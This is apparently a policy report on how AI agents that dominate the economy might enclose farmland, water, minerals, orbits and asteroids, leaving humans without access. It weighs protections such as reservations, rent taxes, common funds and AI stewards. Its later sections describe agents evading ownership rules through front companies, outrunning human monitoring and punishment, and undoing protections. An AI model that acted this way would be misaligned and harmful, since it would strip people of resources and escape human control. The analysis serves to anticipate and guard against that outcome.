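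The Black Death reduced the value of land enough to reopen some of it. It killed perhaps a quarter to a third of Europe's population within about five years but left the land intact. Haddock and Kiesling (2002), in *The Black Death and Property Rights*, argue that the survivors could not profitably work and guard all of it. Some owners let their claims lapse because the land, though still worth something, was not worth enough to justify defending a title to it. Communities went on using part of this land informally as a commons. The scarcity of labour also helped many serfs escape their obligations.

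In the earlier example, where output is the square root of labour times land, rent falls by 18% and wages rise by 22% if a third of the workers die. Guarding costs rise with wages, so the ratio of rent to guarding costs falls by a third. A field that used to earn 1.4 times what it cost to guard now earns 0.93 times that cost. The owner therefore stops guarding it, even if intruders will take all the rent.

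When keeping others out becomes harder, the result is not always open access, because owners can change what they guard. Bell and Parchomovsky (2009) use the example of recorded music in *The Evolution of Private and Open Access Property*. File sharing made it much harder for record companies to keep out people who didn't pay. They kept their copyrights and began selling single tracks online, which made copying less attractive. By 2006, almost as many households were downloading music legally as illegally. An agent that could not watch every well in a valley might similarly stop guarding the aquifer and instead control the electricity that runs the pumps.

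Bell and Parchomovsky also describe the economist Barry Field's theory of why property moves both into and out of common ownership. Medieval England went from individual holdings to common fields, and industrial England went back to individual holdings, while the population grew in both periods. Field compared exclusion costs with governance costs, the costs of making and enforcing rules among people who share a resource. Population growth raises both, and sharing becomes more attractive when exclusion costs rise faster. Agents that could inspect one another's programs would have low governance costs, so they might well hold the valley in common, with humans outside the group.

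### What AI agents would change

The Black Death left fewer workers on the same land, and AI agents would do the opposite by adding many machine workers. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in labour per unit of land raises rent tenfold and cuts the cost of labour, including guards, to a tenth, so rent rises a hundredfold relative to the cost of guarding. Land whose rent once covered 2% of the cost of guarding it would then earn twice what guarding it costs. The ratio still rises a hundredfold if landowners receive 5% of output instead of half.

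Cheap monitoring would first affect people who use a resource only because nobody stops them. Suppose villagers gather firewood worth $50,000 a year from a forest they don't own. If keeping them out takes 20 guards at $10,000 a year each, the owner would lose $150,000 a year by hiring the guards, so he tolerates the villagers. If drones can do the job for $20,000 a year, he gains $30,000 by keeping them out. He might gain more by selling them the wood, if they can pay. English cottagers who had used a common without a legal right were in a similar position.

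Some intruders would still be hard to keep out. Field noted that a more valuable resource attracts more determined intruders. An agent's rivals would also have drones, so guarding a power line in a valley full of competing agents might be very expensive. The expense would help farmers only if the owner gave up guarding the line instead of building stronger defences.

Agents are more likely to leave a resource open to humans if they have no use for what humans want from it. Fertile soil, for example, adds nothing to a field's value as a site for a data centre. Some human uses might also help the agents. Sheep already graze under the panels of many solar farms, which saves the operator from mowing, although a robot might eventually mow for less than it costs to deal with a shepherd.

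Agents might also move their activity to deserts, the open sea or space. In the worked example, usable sites in space would count as new land and lower rent, as the plague did. Cheap grain from the American prairies had a similar effect in the late nineteenth century, when it pushed down farm rents in parts of Europe. But machines can multiply until they fill the new sites, so the fall in rent might not last.

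An agent that moved most of its industry to space would not necessarily leave the valley, even if the valley were a small part of its holdings. Its existing panels would still produce power, and it would keep them while that power was worth more than their upkeep. It would leave sooner if it could use the maintenance robots more profitably elsewhere. It would have no reason to clean up when it left, so the farmers might return to salty wells and fields without topsoil.

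### Eight resources

The table applies the test to eight resources. The ratings are this report's own judgement and assume that agents run most of the economy, give no weight to humans and face no rule that reserves anything for humans.

| Resource | Value to AI agents | Cost of keeping humans out | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | High where it is flat, sunny and near power lines; low elsewhere | Low, since fields do not move and sensors are cheap | The best-connected fields close first; remote ones stay open longest |
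| Fresh water | High in dry places and at dams; lower where seawater would do | Low at a dam; higher for an aquifer with many wells | Closes in dry regions; stays open where rain is plentiful |
| Fisheries | Low, unless agents sell fish | High on the open ocean, but falling | Mostly open, though heat and pollution may kill the fish |
| Wild land | Low for mountains and wet forest; high for sunny desert | Moderate, and falling quickly | Mountains stay open through neglect; deserts close |
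| Minerals | High for rich ores; low for ordinary rock | Low, because rich deposits are at few sites | Rich deposits close |
| Sunlight on Earth | High until power from space is cheaper | The same as for the land beneath it | Closes along with the land, and may reopen later |
| Orbits | High for communications and computing | Low for anyone who controls the launch sites | Open in law, increasingly closed in practice |
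| Asteroids | Low at first, very high once industry is in space | Almost nothing, since few humans can reach them | Agents take them before most humans could |

The ratings for orbits and asteroids depend on an unusual way of keeping others out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so nobody can legally close off an orbit. But satellites can crowd a useful orbit until it is unsafe to add more. An agent that controlled the world's few large launch sites could also keep humans out of the rest of the solar system without guarding anything beyond Earth.

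The resources most likely to stay open would not support many people. The world's wild fish catch is about 90 million tonnes a year, or about 30 grams a day for each of eight billion people, including heads and bones. Mountain forests can provide timber, game and grazing, but they are too steep and cold for much farming. Humans could lose most of their food supply while keeping access to a large part of Earth's surface.

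The ratings for farmland and sunlight are the least certain because they depend on how soon power from space becomes cheaper than power from the ground. If that happens within a few doublings of the economy, agents might never want most fields. If it takes longer, they might cover the fields with solar panels first and later have little reason to remove them.

### A moor and a mountain terrace

In England and Wales, a law reopened land that its owners still wanted to control. The Countryside and Rights of Way Act 2000 gave everyone a right to walk on mapped mountain, moor, heath and down, and on registered common land. The right took full effect in 2005, after officials had drawn the maps. It covers about 8% of England and about a fifth of Wales.

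Parliament opened the moors to walkers after they had campaigned for more than a century. Guarding the land had not become more expensive, and its owners had not lost interest in it. But Parliament chose land where a walker does little harm and left out gardens and most cultivated fields, so *λ* was already small, which probably made the law easier to pass. Anyone who arrives on foot has the new right, whether or not they live nearby. An owner can close the land for up to 28 days a year but cannot cancel the right, although Parliament could repeal the act.

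The right is secure but narrow. Walkers may not camp, fish, light fires or take plants. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, they have a right of access but not of withdrawal. The act did not restore the grazing and turf-cutting that villagers had lost through enclosure.

Across much of upland Europe, land reopened because it was no longer worth farming. From the 1950s, many families left the mountains of Spain, Italy and southern France for the towns. Machines worked poorly on narrow terraces, and farmers on flatter land could grow food for less. Scrub and then forest covered many of the abandoned fields. Forest Europe, an intergovernmental body, reports that the continent's forest area grew by about 9% between 1990 and 2020, partly through planting and partly through such regrowth.

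Hikers, hunters, mushroom pickers and wolves gained the use of some of this land. What people may do there depends on national law, and often on whether the owner is around to object. In practice, a neighbour who gathers firewood on an abandoned terrace may get more from it than a walker gets from an English moor. But the owner or his heirs usually still hold the title and can take the land back. Solar developers in Spain have offered landowners much higher rents than farmers pay for poor, dry fields, so owners may again close off land that people gave up as worthless for wheat.

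Both cases are very different from the valley in the scenario. The moors opened because the people who wanted access could vote, and the terraces opened because nobody had a better use for them. If humans lost political power, land could reopen to them only as the terraces did, after AI agents had abandoned it.

### Whether abundance would make property pointless

Some people hope that AI will make goods so plentiful that nobody will bother to own them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1751 that if nature gave everyone more than enough of everything, there would be no reason to divide it up, since what one person took would not harm anyone else. He noted that people leave air in common, and also land in fertile countries with few inhabitants.

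Hume was right about things that exist in larger amounts than anyone wants. But his example of land also shows how this kind of abundance ends, because people divide up the land once there are enough of them to need it. Abundance depends on how much of a resource there is compared with the demand for it, and AI agents would multiply the demand. Factories can make more chips and robots, which all need space and power, but they can't make more land.

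During the twentieth century, clothes, lamps and radios became far cheaper relative to wages, yet land did not lose its value. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and found that real prices rose strongly after the Second World War, with rising land prices accounting for about 80% of the increase. Limits on building probably caused part of this, so the increase doesn't reflect a shortage of sites alone. Still, people can become much richer in manufactured goods while land becomes harder to afford.

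Abundant energy would not necessarily keep the valley open either. Cheap fusion could remove the need for solar panels on the fields, but its waste heat could still make the land useless to farmers. Space has much more room for solar panels and for releasing waste heat, but humans would benefit from energy there only if they could reach it or if its owners sent some to Earth.

Property can survive even when a good costs almost nothing to copy, as recorded music shows. One more listener takes nothing from the record company, so *λ* is zero, but the company still excludes people because it can charge those it lets in. Agents that controlled a cheap supply of food or power might do the same if humans had something the agents wanted.

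The hopeful view is partly right, because abundance could reduce how much humans lose when they can no longer use a resource. If machines could grow food with a hundredth of today's farmland, people could give up most of their fields without going hungry. They would still need the remaining hundredth, as well as water and power, from someone who could not simply cut them off.

Cheaper manufacturing can also speed up the closure of open resources, because it lowers the price of fences, cameras and drones. According to Hornbeck, barbed wire could succeed on a large scale only because the Bessemer process had made strong steel cheap. The price of a hundred pounds of wire fell from $20 in 1874 to $1.80 in 1897, and farmers and ranchers used the wire to fence the plains.

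## Institutions that could reserve resources for humans

The English moors opened to the public because voters could change the law. Humans still write almost all the law about land and water, so they could reserve a share of both before AI agents want most of these resources. They would need to justify that share and design laws that keep working after the people who wrote them have lost much of their power.

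### Why humans might be owed a share

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that God gave the earth to all people in common and that a person makes part of it his own by working on it. Whoever gathers acorns, for example, owns them because he did the work of gathering. But he may take only what he can use before it spoils, and he must leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else, a duty philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Locke thought that fencing a field harms nobody where land is plentiful, because enough remains for others, just as a man who drinks from a river leaves enough water for his neighbour.

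AI agents that covered most of the valley with solar panels would break the proviso, because the farmers could not find enough equally good land elsewhere. It is less clear what the agents would then owe the farmers. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that taking land is acceptable if it leaves other people no worse off than if the land had stayed open. On that view, agents could close the whole valley as long as they kept the farmers well fed.

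Locke's defence of enclosure could also be used against the farmers. He estimated that a cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as an equally good acre left wild, so a man who lives off ten enclosed acres in effect gives ninety back to mankind. By this standard he called uncultivated land in America waste. An AI agent could make the same argument for replacing crops with solar panels, which capture about twenty times as much of the sunlight. But Locke assumed that other people would benefit from the extra produce, and they would not benefit if agents used all the power for their own projects.

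The American writer Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), went further and concluded that "we must make land common property". By land George meant every natural material, force and opportunity, which would include sunlight, ores and orbits. Nobody made these things, and land becomes more valuable mainly because the society around it grows. *The ABC of taxation*, a book by one of his followers, quotes a distinction between George's view, that people have an equal right to use land, and "the joint or common right", which it describes as a right to the land's rent. Under a right to rent, a farmer in the valley could lose his field to a higher bidder and still have a claim to part of what the bidder pays.

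Both arguments assume that the claimants are human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen if some AI systems had interests that mattered morally too. Such minds might think faster than humans, feel more pleasure and need less to live on. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would support 120 times as much life. Someone who cared only about total welfare would give the digital minds all the resources once humans were no longer useful.

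Most people reject that conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more ordinary principles also cause problems. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year to divide equally among 8 billion people, which is $10,000 each. It admits 80 million digital minds on equal terms, and their number doubles every year. After seven years, they outnumber humans and can outvote them. After ten years, each recipient gets about $890, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would not feed a person in most countries.

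*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom mix two kinds of claim. They define "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who get more welfare than a human from the same resources, but one of their main reasons for expecting strong claims is that digital minds would be numerous. The difference matters because a limit on copying would contain claims based on numbers but not the claim of a single mind with enormous needs. An agent that runs a dam expertly may also feel nothing, in which case most theories of welfare would give it no claim to the river.

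Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This would produce almost as much total welfare as giving digital minds everything. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much richer. Whether 0.01% is generous or far too little depends on the resource. That share of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the same share of Earth's land is less than two square metres per person. Any rule that reserves a share for humans therefore has to specify which resources it covers.

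### Reserving an income or reserving land

The designs below differ in what they set aside and in who has to cooperate for people to receive anything.

| Design | What it reserves | Who holds it | What people receive | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence income | Part of total output | A government | Regular payments | Food and housing prices outrun the payments |
| Human reservation | Particular land, water and energy | Humans, alone or in groups | Use of the resource itself | Owners let agents in through leases or front companies |
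| Rent tax | Income from land | Landowners keep the titles and a government collects the rent | An equal dividend | Nobody can make the strongest owners pay |
| Common fund | Shares and other investments | A public corporation | A dividend | Politicians spend the income on something else |
| Ban on claiming territory | Ownership of places in space | Nobody | Freedom to go there | Few people can get there |
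| AI steward | Control of a resource's management | An AI system acting for the users | Whatever the users' rules grant | The users cannot check or replace the steward |

In his slides, Korinek briefly lists three possible responses to the scarcity of irreproducible factors. A government could guarantee every human a subsistence income, give humans restricted property rights in a "human reservation", or steer technological progress in a helpful direction.

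A subsistence income is the simplest of these to run, but a fixed sum of money would not be enough if machines bid up the price of land. In the earlier wage and rent example, rent rose tenfold as machines became cheaper to run. The government would have to tie payments to the price of food and housing, and these would take a growing share of its budget just as land became most valuable to agents. Korinek notes that technology may also reduce the income people need, for instance by making food cheaper.

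A human reservation avoids the problem of prices because people hold the land itself. Korinek doesn't specify the restrictions, but they would have to cover more than ownership. If only humans could own farmland but anyone could rent it, landlords would lease it to data centres and tenant farmers would lose it as before. Even if the rule also banned leases to AI agents, an agent could still operate through a company with human shareholders. Some foreigners have done this in Thailand, which generally bars them from owning land, by using companies whose Thai shareholders hold the shares in name only.

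Any rule that keeps out the highest bidder gives landowners a reason to evade it. Restricting what agents can spend could make evasion harder. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that AI agents might trade with one another in separate currencies, partly so that a crash in their markets would not spread to the human economy. If those currencies could buy computing time but not farmland, agents could grow rich without outbidding farmers. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, so people would have to be able to exchange some of the agents' currency for ordinary money, and a landowner with a good offer would look for a way to do so.

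A reservation also has to protect the water and climate that its land depends on. Farmers in a valley that no agent may enter could still lose their crops if agents dammed the river upstream or released enough heat to change the climate. The reservation would need a guaranteed flow of water into the valley and a planet-wide limit on waste heat.

Steering technology would reduce the pressure on land instead of dividing land between humans and AI agents. Governments could fund research into growing food on less land, or into generating power in space before agents cover farmland with solar panels. This could help while humans still decide what researchers work on, but once AI agents do most research, they could choose the directions that suit them.

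### Taxing rent and sharing it equally

George thought taking land from its owners would cause needless disruption. He proposed letting them keep, sell or bequeath their titles while the state taxed away nearly all the rent. He wanted the revenue to pay for government in place of all other taxes. Many later supporters would distribute at least part of it equally to everyone.

Suppose the rent on all land is *R* a year and there are *N* people. If the tax collects all the rent and the proceeds are divided equally, each person gets *R*/*N*, exactly enough to rent one *N*th of the land by value. If AI agents drive rents up a hundredfold, the dividend also rises a hundredfold, so each person can still afford the same share. A subsistence income would not automatically rise with the price of land.

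Natural resources now earn less than 5% of the world's income of roughly $100 trillion, so a full tax on rent, divided equally among 8 billion people, would pay each person no more than about $625 a year. If output grew tenfold and half of it went to owners of land and other natural resources, the dividend would be $62,500. But it would protect humans only if they alone received it. If digital minds also received dividends and kept copying themselves, each human's share would shrink with every copy.

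A rent tax would also limit what people lose by selling land too early. In the earlier example, the farmer valued a plot at 19 years' rent and a more patient agent valued it at 99. If a tax takes 90% of the rent, these values fall to 1.9 and 9.9 years' rent. The agent can still outbid the farmer, but most of the income from the land reaches the farmer as a dividend. If the law forbids people to sell their future dividends, he cannot give up that income in a bad year.

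Under the tax, some farmers could still have to leave their fields. A farmer who stayed would owe tax on what a data centre would pay for his land. If his field were of average value, his dividend would cover the tax. A flat, sunny field beside a power line would be worth far more than average, so he would have to pay the difference himself or move to cheaper land.

Extending the tax to AI companies' profits would be harder than taxing land. *Korinek & Stiglitz*, a summary of the two economists' paper on a website that promotes George's ideas, explains that tax officials know how to value large numbers of plots. But there is no agreed way to separate an AI company's rent from its reward for inventing something. An agent that owned both a field and the computers on it could report that as much of its income as possible came from the computers.

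A more basic difficulty is collecting the tax. Landowners would have a strong reason to resist a tax that takes nearly all the rent from their land, and AI agents might be the largest landowners.

### Alaska's fund

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which a public corporation invests. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports a total return of $114.5 billion since the fund's first deposit in 1977. Of this, $51.4 billion has gone to dividends and state services. By October 2026 the fund was worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

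The latest dividend is small by comparison. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) sets it at $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment. The journalist Mark Sabbatini writes in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026) that war in Iran had raised oil prices, which gave the state extra revenue for the $200. The remaining $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest on record after inflation. Payments to a little over 600,000 people come to about $0.7 billion, while the fund sent $3.8 billion to the state budget in its last financial year. If the state had paid out the full $3.8 billion, each recipient would have received roughly $6,000.

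A formula in state law set the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend for more than thirty years. In 2016 the governor vetoed close to half of the dividend, and three current and former state senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports that the court held that lawmakers and the governor decide how to use the fund's income through the ordinary budget. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor proposed dividends of about $3,900 in 2025 and lawmakers approved $1,000.

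The constitution protected the fund's capital, which has grown for half a century, but not the payments, so politicians could cut them. Those politicians answered to the people who received the money, and they spent much of the rest on services for the same people. A government that depended on AI agents for its revenue would have less reason to answer to its people or to spend money on services for them.

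A similar fund could buy shares in AI companies while the shares are still for sale, which would give people some of the income from machines even if they owned no land. But the fund would depend on those companies paying their shareholders. People would also have to use the dividends to buy food and water from somebody, because the payments would not give them a right to use any resources themselves.

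A federal law of 1980 also reserves the use of natural resources in Alaska, rather than income from them. It gives rural residents who hunt and fish for food on federal land priority over other users when there is not enough game or fish for everyone. A family that relies on salmon is less exposed to cuts in the state dividend but more exposed to poor salmon runs.

### Space that nobody may own

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the nearest thing to a law that reserves resources for all of humanity. It bans territorial claims, makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", and gives every country free access to the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But the treaty sets aside no share for anyone, and it leaves unclear whether a company may keep what it mines.

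The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It requires its members to set up an international system for mining once mining becomes feasible, with the benefits shared equitably. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and none of them has launched people into space on its own.

Countries with more interest in mining have taken the opposite course. A 2015 American law lets US citizens and companies own, use and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to NASA (2026). Russia and China had not signed as of May, according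 to Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that the principles apply only to governments' civil activities, not directly to companies.

The mining laws follow a distinction that Locke made about fishing. He called the ocean a "great and still remaining Common of Mankind", but thought that a fish belonged to whoever caught it. This works for fish as long as enough are left to breed, though it works badly for an asteroid, because a company that is allowed to keep everything it digs up can remove the whole asteroid without claiming to own it.

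Humans who stay on Earth would therefore get nothing from space under present law unless a government taxed the miners or held shares in them. The history of the treaties also shows why a rule for sharing revenue is hard to write early. Countries readily accepted a broad principle when nobody could mine anything, but when the Moon Agreement proposed sharing revenue, the countries most likely to earn it stayed out. AI companies and their governments may well react the same way to a plan for sharing rent.

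### AI systems as stewards

Farmers who could not keep up with AI agents might appoint their own AI as a steward. It could meter the river day and night, detect an illegal pump within minutes and take the owner to court. *Kami of the Commons* explores a world in which every shared resource has such a steward. In Shinto, a kami is a spirit that inhabits a place such as a forest or river. One precedent is terra0, an art project that proposed a forest that would own itself through a computer program, sell its timber and reinvest the proceeds. Another is GainForest, which uses machine learning and satellite images to monitor forests and direct conservation money.

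For *Kami of the Commons*, Hu (2026) gathered fifteen people in Chiang Mai, Thailand, on 31 January 2026 for a three-hour workshop. They designed AI stewards for family life, a digital archive and a community's resources, and then attacked one another's designs. Hu describes the result as a provocation and not an empirical study, so it is useful as a list of ways such stewards could fail, not as evidence of how often they would.

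One problem is that a river steward and a forest steward might each serve its own users faithfully and still disagree over a dam. People who use both the river and the forest would have to live with whatever the two systems agreed. Another problem is that a steward needs sensors everywhere, and those sensors also monitor the people it serves. Once users know what the steward rewards, they will learn to satisfy its measurements instead of conserving the resource. Hu also argues that people need a right to leave a commons whose steward they dislike, but farmers could leave only by giving up the river.

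The hardest problem is deciding who governs the steward. It would hold keys, money and legal powers that its users might not be able to inspect, and a steward designed by a company might favour that company. Hu proposes that the users govern it as another commons, but acknowledges that this leads to an endless chain in which "the stewards need stewards".

A loyal steward might also be too weak to negotiate well. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If the farmers could afford only last year's model while the data centre used the newest, their steward might lose every negotiation. Stewards therefore make the most sense alongside some other rule. They could help farmers detect a broken promise, but someone would still have to enforce the promise.

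### What happened to Native American reservations

In treaties of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Native American tribes gave up most of their land to the United States and reserved the rest for themselves. Anderson and McChesney studied how the two sides reached those treaties, but what happened afterward is more relevant here because it offers some evidence about how long a stronger party keeps its promise to reserve resources for weaker ones.

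Some legal protections for land failed soon after the land became valuable. A treaty of 1868 set aside the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Sioux tribes have refused the money because they want the land back.

Most of the loss came through an ordinary law, the Dawes Act of 1887. Tribes had held much of their reservation land in common, but the act let the government divide it into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust, usually for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. The government counted the leftover land as surplus and opened much of it to settlers. Many supporters of the act believed that private farms would make Native Americans prosperous. Like Locke,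 they judged what a family needed by roughly what it could farm, and they treated the rest as spare.

Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, a loss of roughly two-thirds. Sales and transfers of surplus land accounted for around 60 million acres of the loss. Poor owners sold most of the rest or lost it because they could not pay property tax. The loss averaged only 2.2% a year, which might not look like a crisis in any single year, but a human reservation that shrank at that rate would lose half its land every 31 years.

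Strict treaty terms did not protect the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation. An 1867 treaty said the tribes could cede more of the land only if three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress opened the land to settlers anyway, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

Some of what remained has lasted. Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the existing trusts indefinitely, so owners could no longer freely sell trust land. The government now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that setting up a reservation in Montana had also reserved enough river water to make the land useful, even though the agreement did not mention water. In 2020 it ruled that a large reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for purposes of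 criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. By then, people outside the tribe owned most of the land there.

The comparison with a human reservation holds where a stronger party controls the legislature, the courts and the army, and then finds a use for land it had promised to leave alone. It also shows the danger of dividing shared land into plots that individuals can sell, since each sale may look reasonable to the seller even as the group loses its territory.

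The comparison with Native American reservations fails in two ways. Humans today own nearly all the land and make the law, so they could design a reservation from a position of strength that the tribes never had. But Native Americans shared a society with people who could come to sympathise with them. They gained citizenship by a general law in 1924, and many could eventually vote, sue and persuade judges. AI agents that gave humans no weight would not make sympathetic judges. The tribes lost two-thirds of their land even though many people in that society wished them well, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a written promise to bind AI agents that are indifferent to humans.

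### Ostrom's principles when AI agents are the strongest users

Suppose the farmers share the river with AI agents under rules that satisfy all of Ostrom's design principles, and the agents then become too fast to monitor and too strong to punish.

Monitoring fails because a person with a gauge cannot track thousands of pumps that change their rates every second. The farmers could use an AI monitor, but Ostrom's principle requires monitors to answer to the users, and the farmers might be unable to tell whether an AI monitor did. Graduated penalties also fail. A small fine for a first offence deters a neighbour who will be back at the river next week and wants to keep his standing there, but it does not deter an agent that can ignore the fine or whose first offence is to take the whole river.

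Other principles depend on the same power. The farmers could not defend the river's boundary, and an agent that copies itself can turn one authorised user into a thousand. Cheap local courts help only if the losing side obeys them. The principle that outside governments should respect the users' rules works only if those governments can make others respect them too. Nesting the river's rules inside those of a larger region does not solve the problem if agents are strongest there as well.

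Two of Ostrom's principles could harm humans even if the agents followed them faithfully. Ostrom found that lasting groups match what each user takes to what the user contributes. Garrido-Merchán states that a commons is unstable if members can take without contributing. If agents built the dams, repaired the canals and paid for the sensors, under that principle they would be entitled to nearly all the water. Ostrom also found that in these groups most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them. If every agent counts as a user, the agents can vote to reduce the farmers' share. If no agent does, the agents have less reason to obey the rules because they had no part in making them, and they are stronger than the farmers.

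A human share would therefore have to be an exception to Ostrom's model, fixed in advance regardless of how much humans contributed or how many there were. Her other principles could still govern how humans divided that share. Farmers with a guaranteed flow of water, for example, would have to decide who got how much, and they could still monitor and fine one another.

### Rules for before and after

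Some protections depend mostly on what people do before AI agents dominate. Engineers could build the valley's dam with an outlet that always lets a minimum flow through, so that the farmers would get water without asking anyone or going to court. Governments could give every citizen shares in a fund while the shares were still cheap, put farmland into trusts that no owner can break up, or keep data centres away from the best fields. Tomašev and colleagues recommend setting limits on agent markets in advance, because software makes thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to intervene.

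Any of these measures could eventually be undone. An agent that controlled the dam could block the outlet, and a later legislature could dissolve the trust. But early rules can make human access the default, so that someone would have to act to take the water away, whereas a rent tax or dividend continues only if someone keeps paying it. That difference would matter if agents were busy or divided among themselves, but less if a single agent wanted the river.

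Timing matters most for rules that limit how many digital minds there are and how many votes they get. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. Someone who copies himself might have to share a single vote with the copies. They argue that such limits need not discriminate, because human societies would surely adopt them if people could produce a baby every few minutes. Humans could pass these rules while they are the majority, but once digital minds could outvote them, any limit would need the digital minds' consent.

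To enforce rules that need continual enforcement, humans could try to keep control of something the agents need, such as chip factories or the electricity supply, so that the agents would lose more than they gained by breaking a rule. This protection would last only until the agents built their own supply, which they would have strong reason to do as their robot economy grew.

Other AI agents would then have to do the enforcing. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement. These minds would keep the farmers' water flowing out of conviction, without needing to fear human punishment, and would restrain any agent that tried to stop it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is right to engineer minds to consent. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to altering a child's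 genes for that purpose.

Designers would also have to make the commitment survive repeated redesign, since each generation of agents would help to build the next. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing the commitment on intact, the chance that it survives 47 generations, one for each year between the Dawes Act and the end of allotment, is 62%. If each generation's chance is 99.9%, the chance of survival rises to 95%. If a new generation arrived every four months, 47 generations would take less than 16 years.
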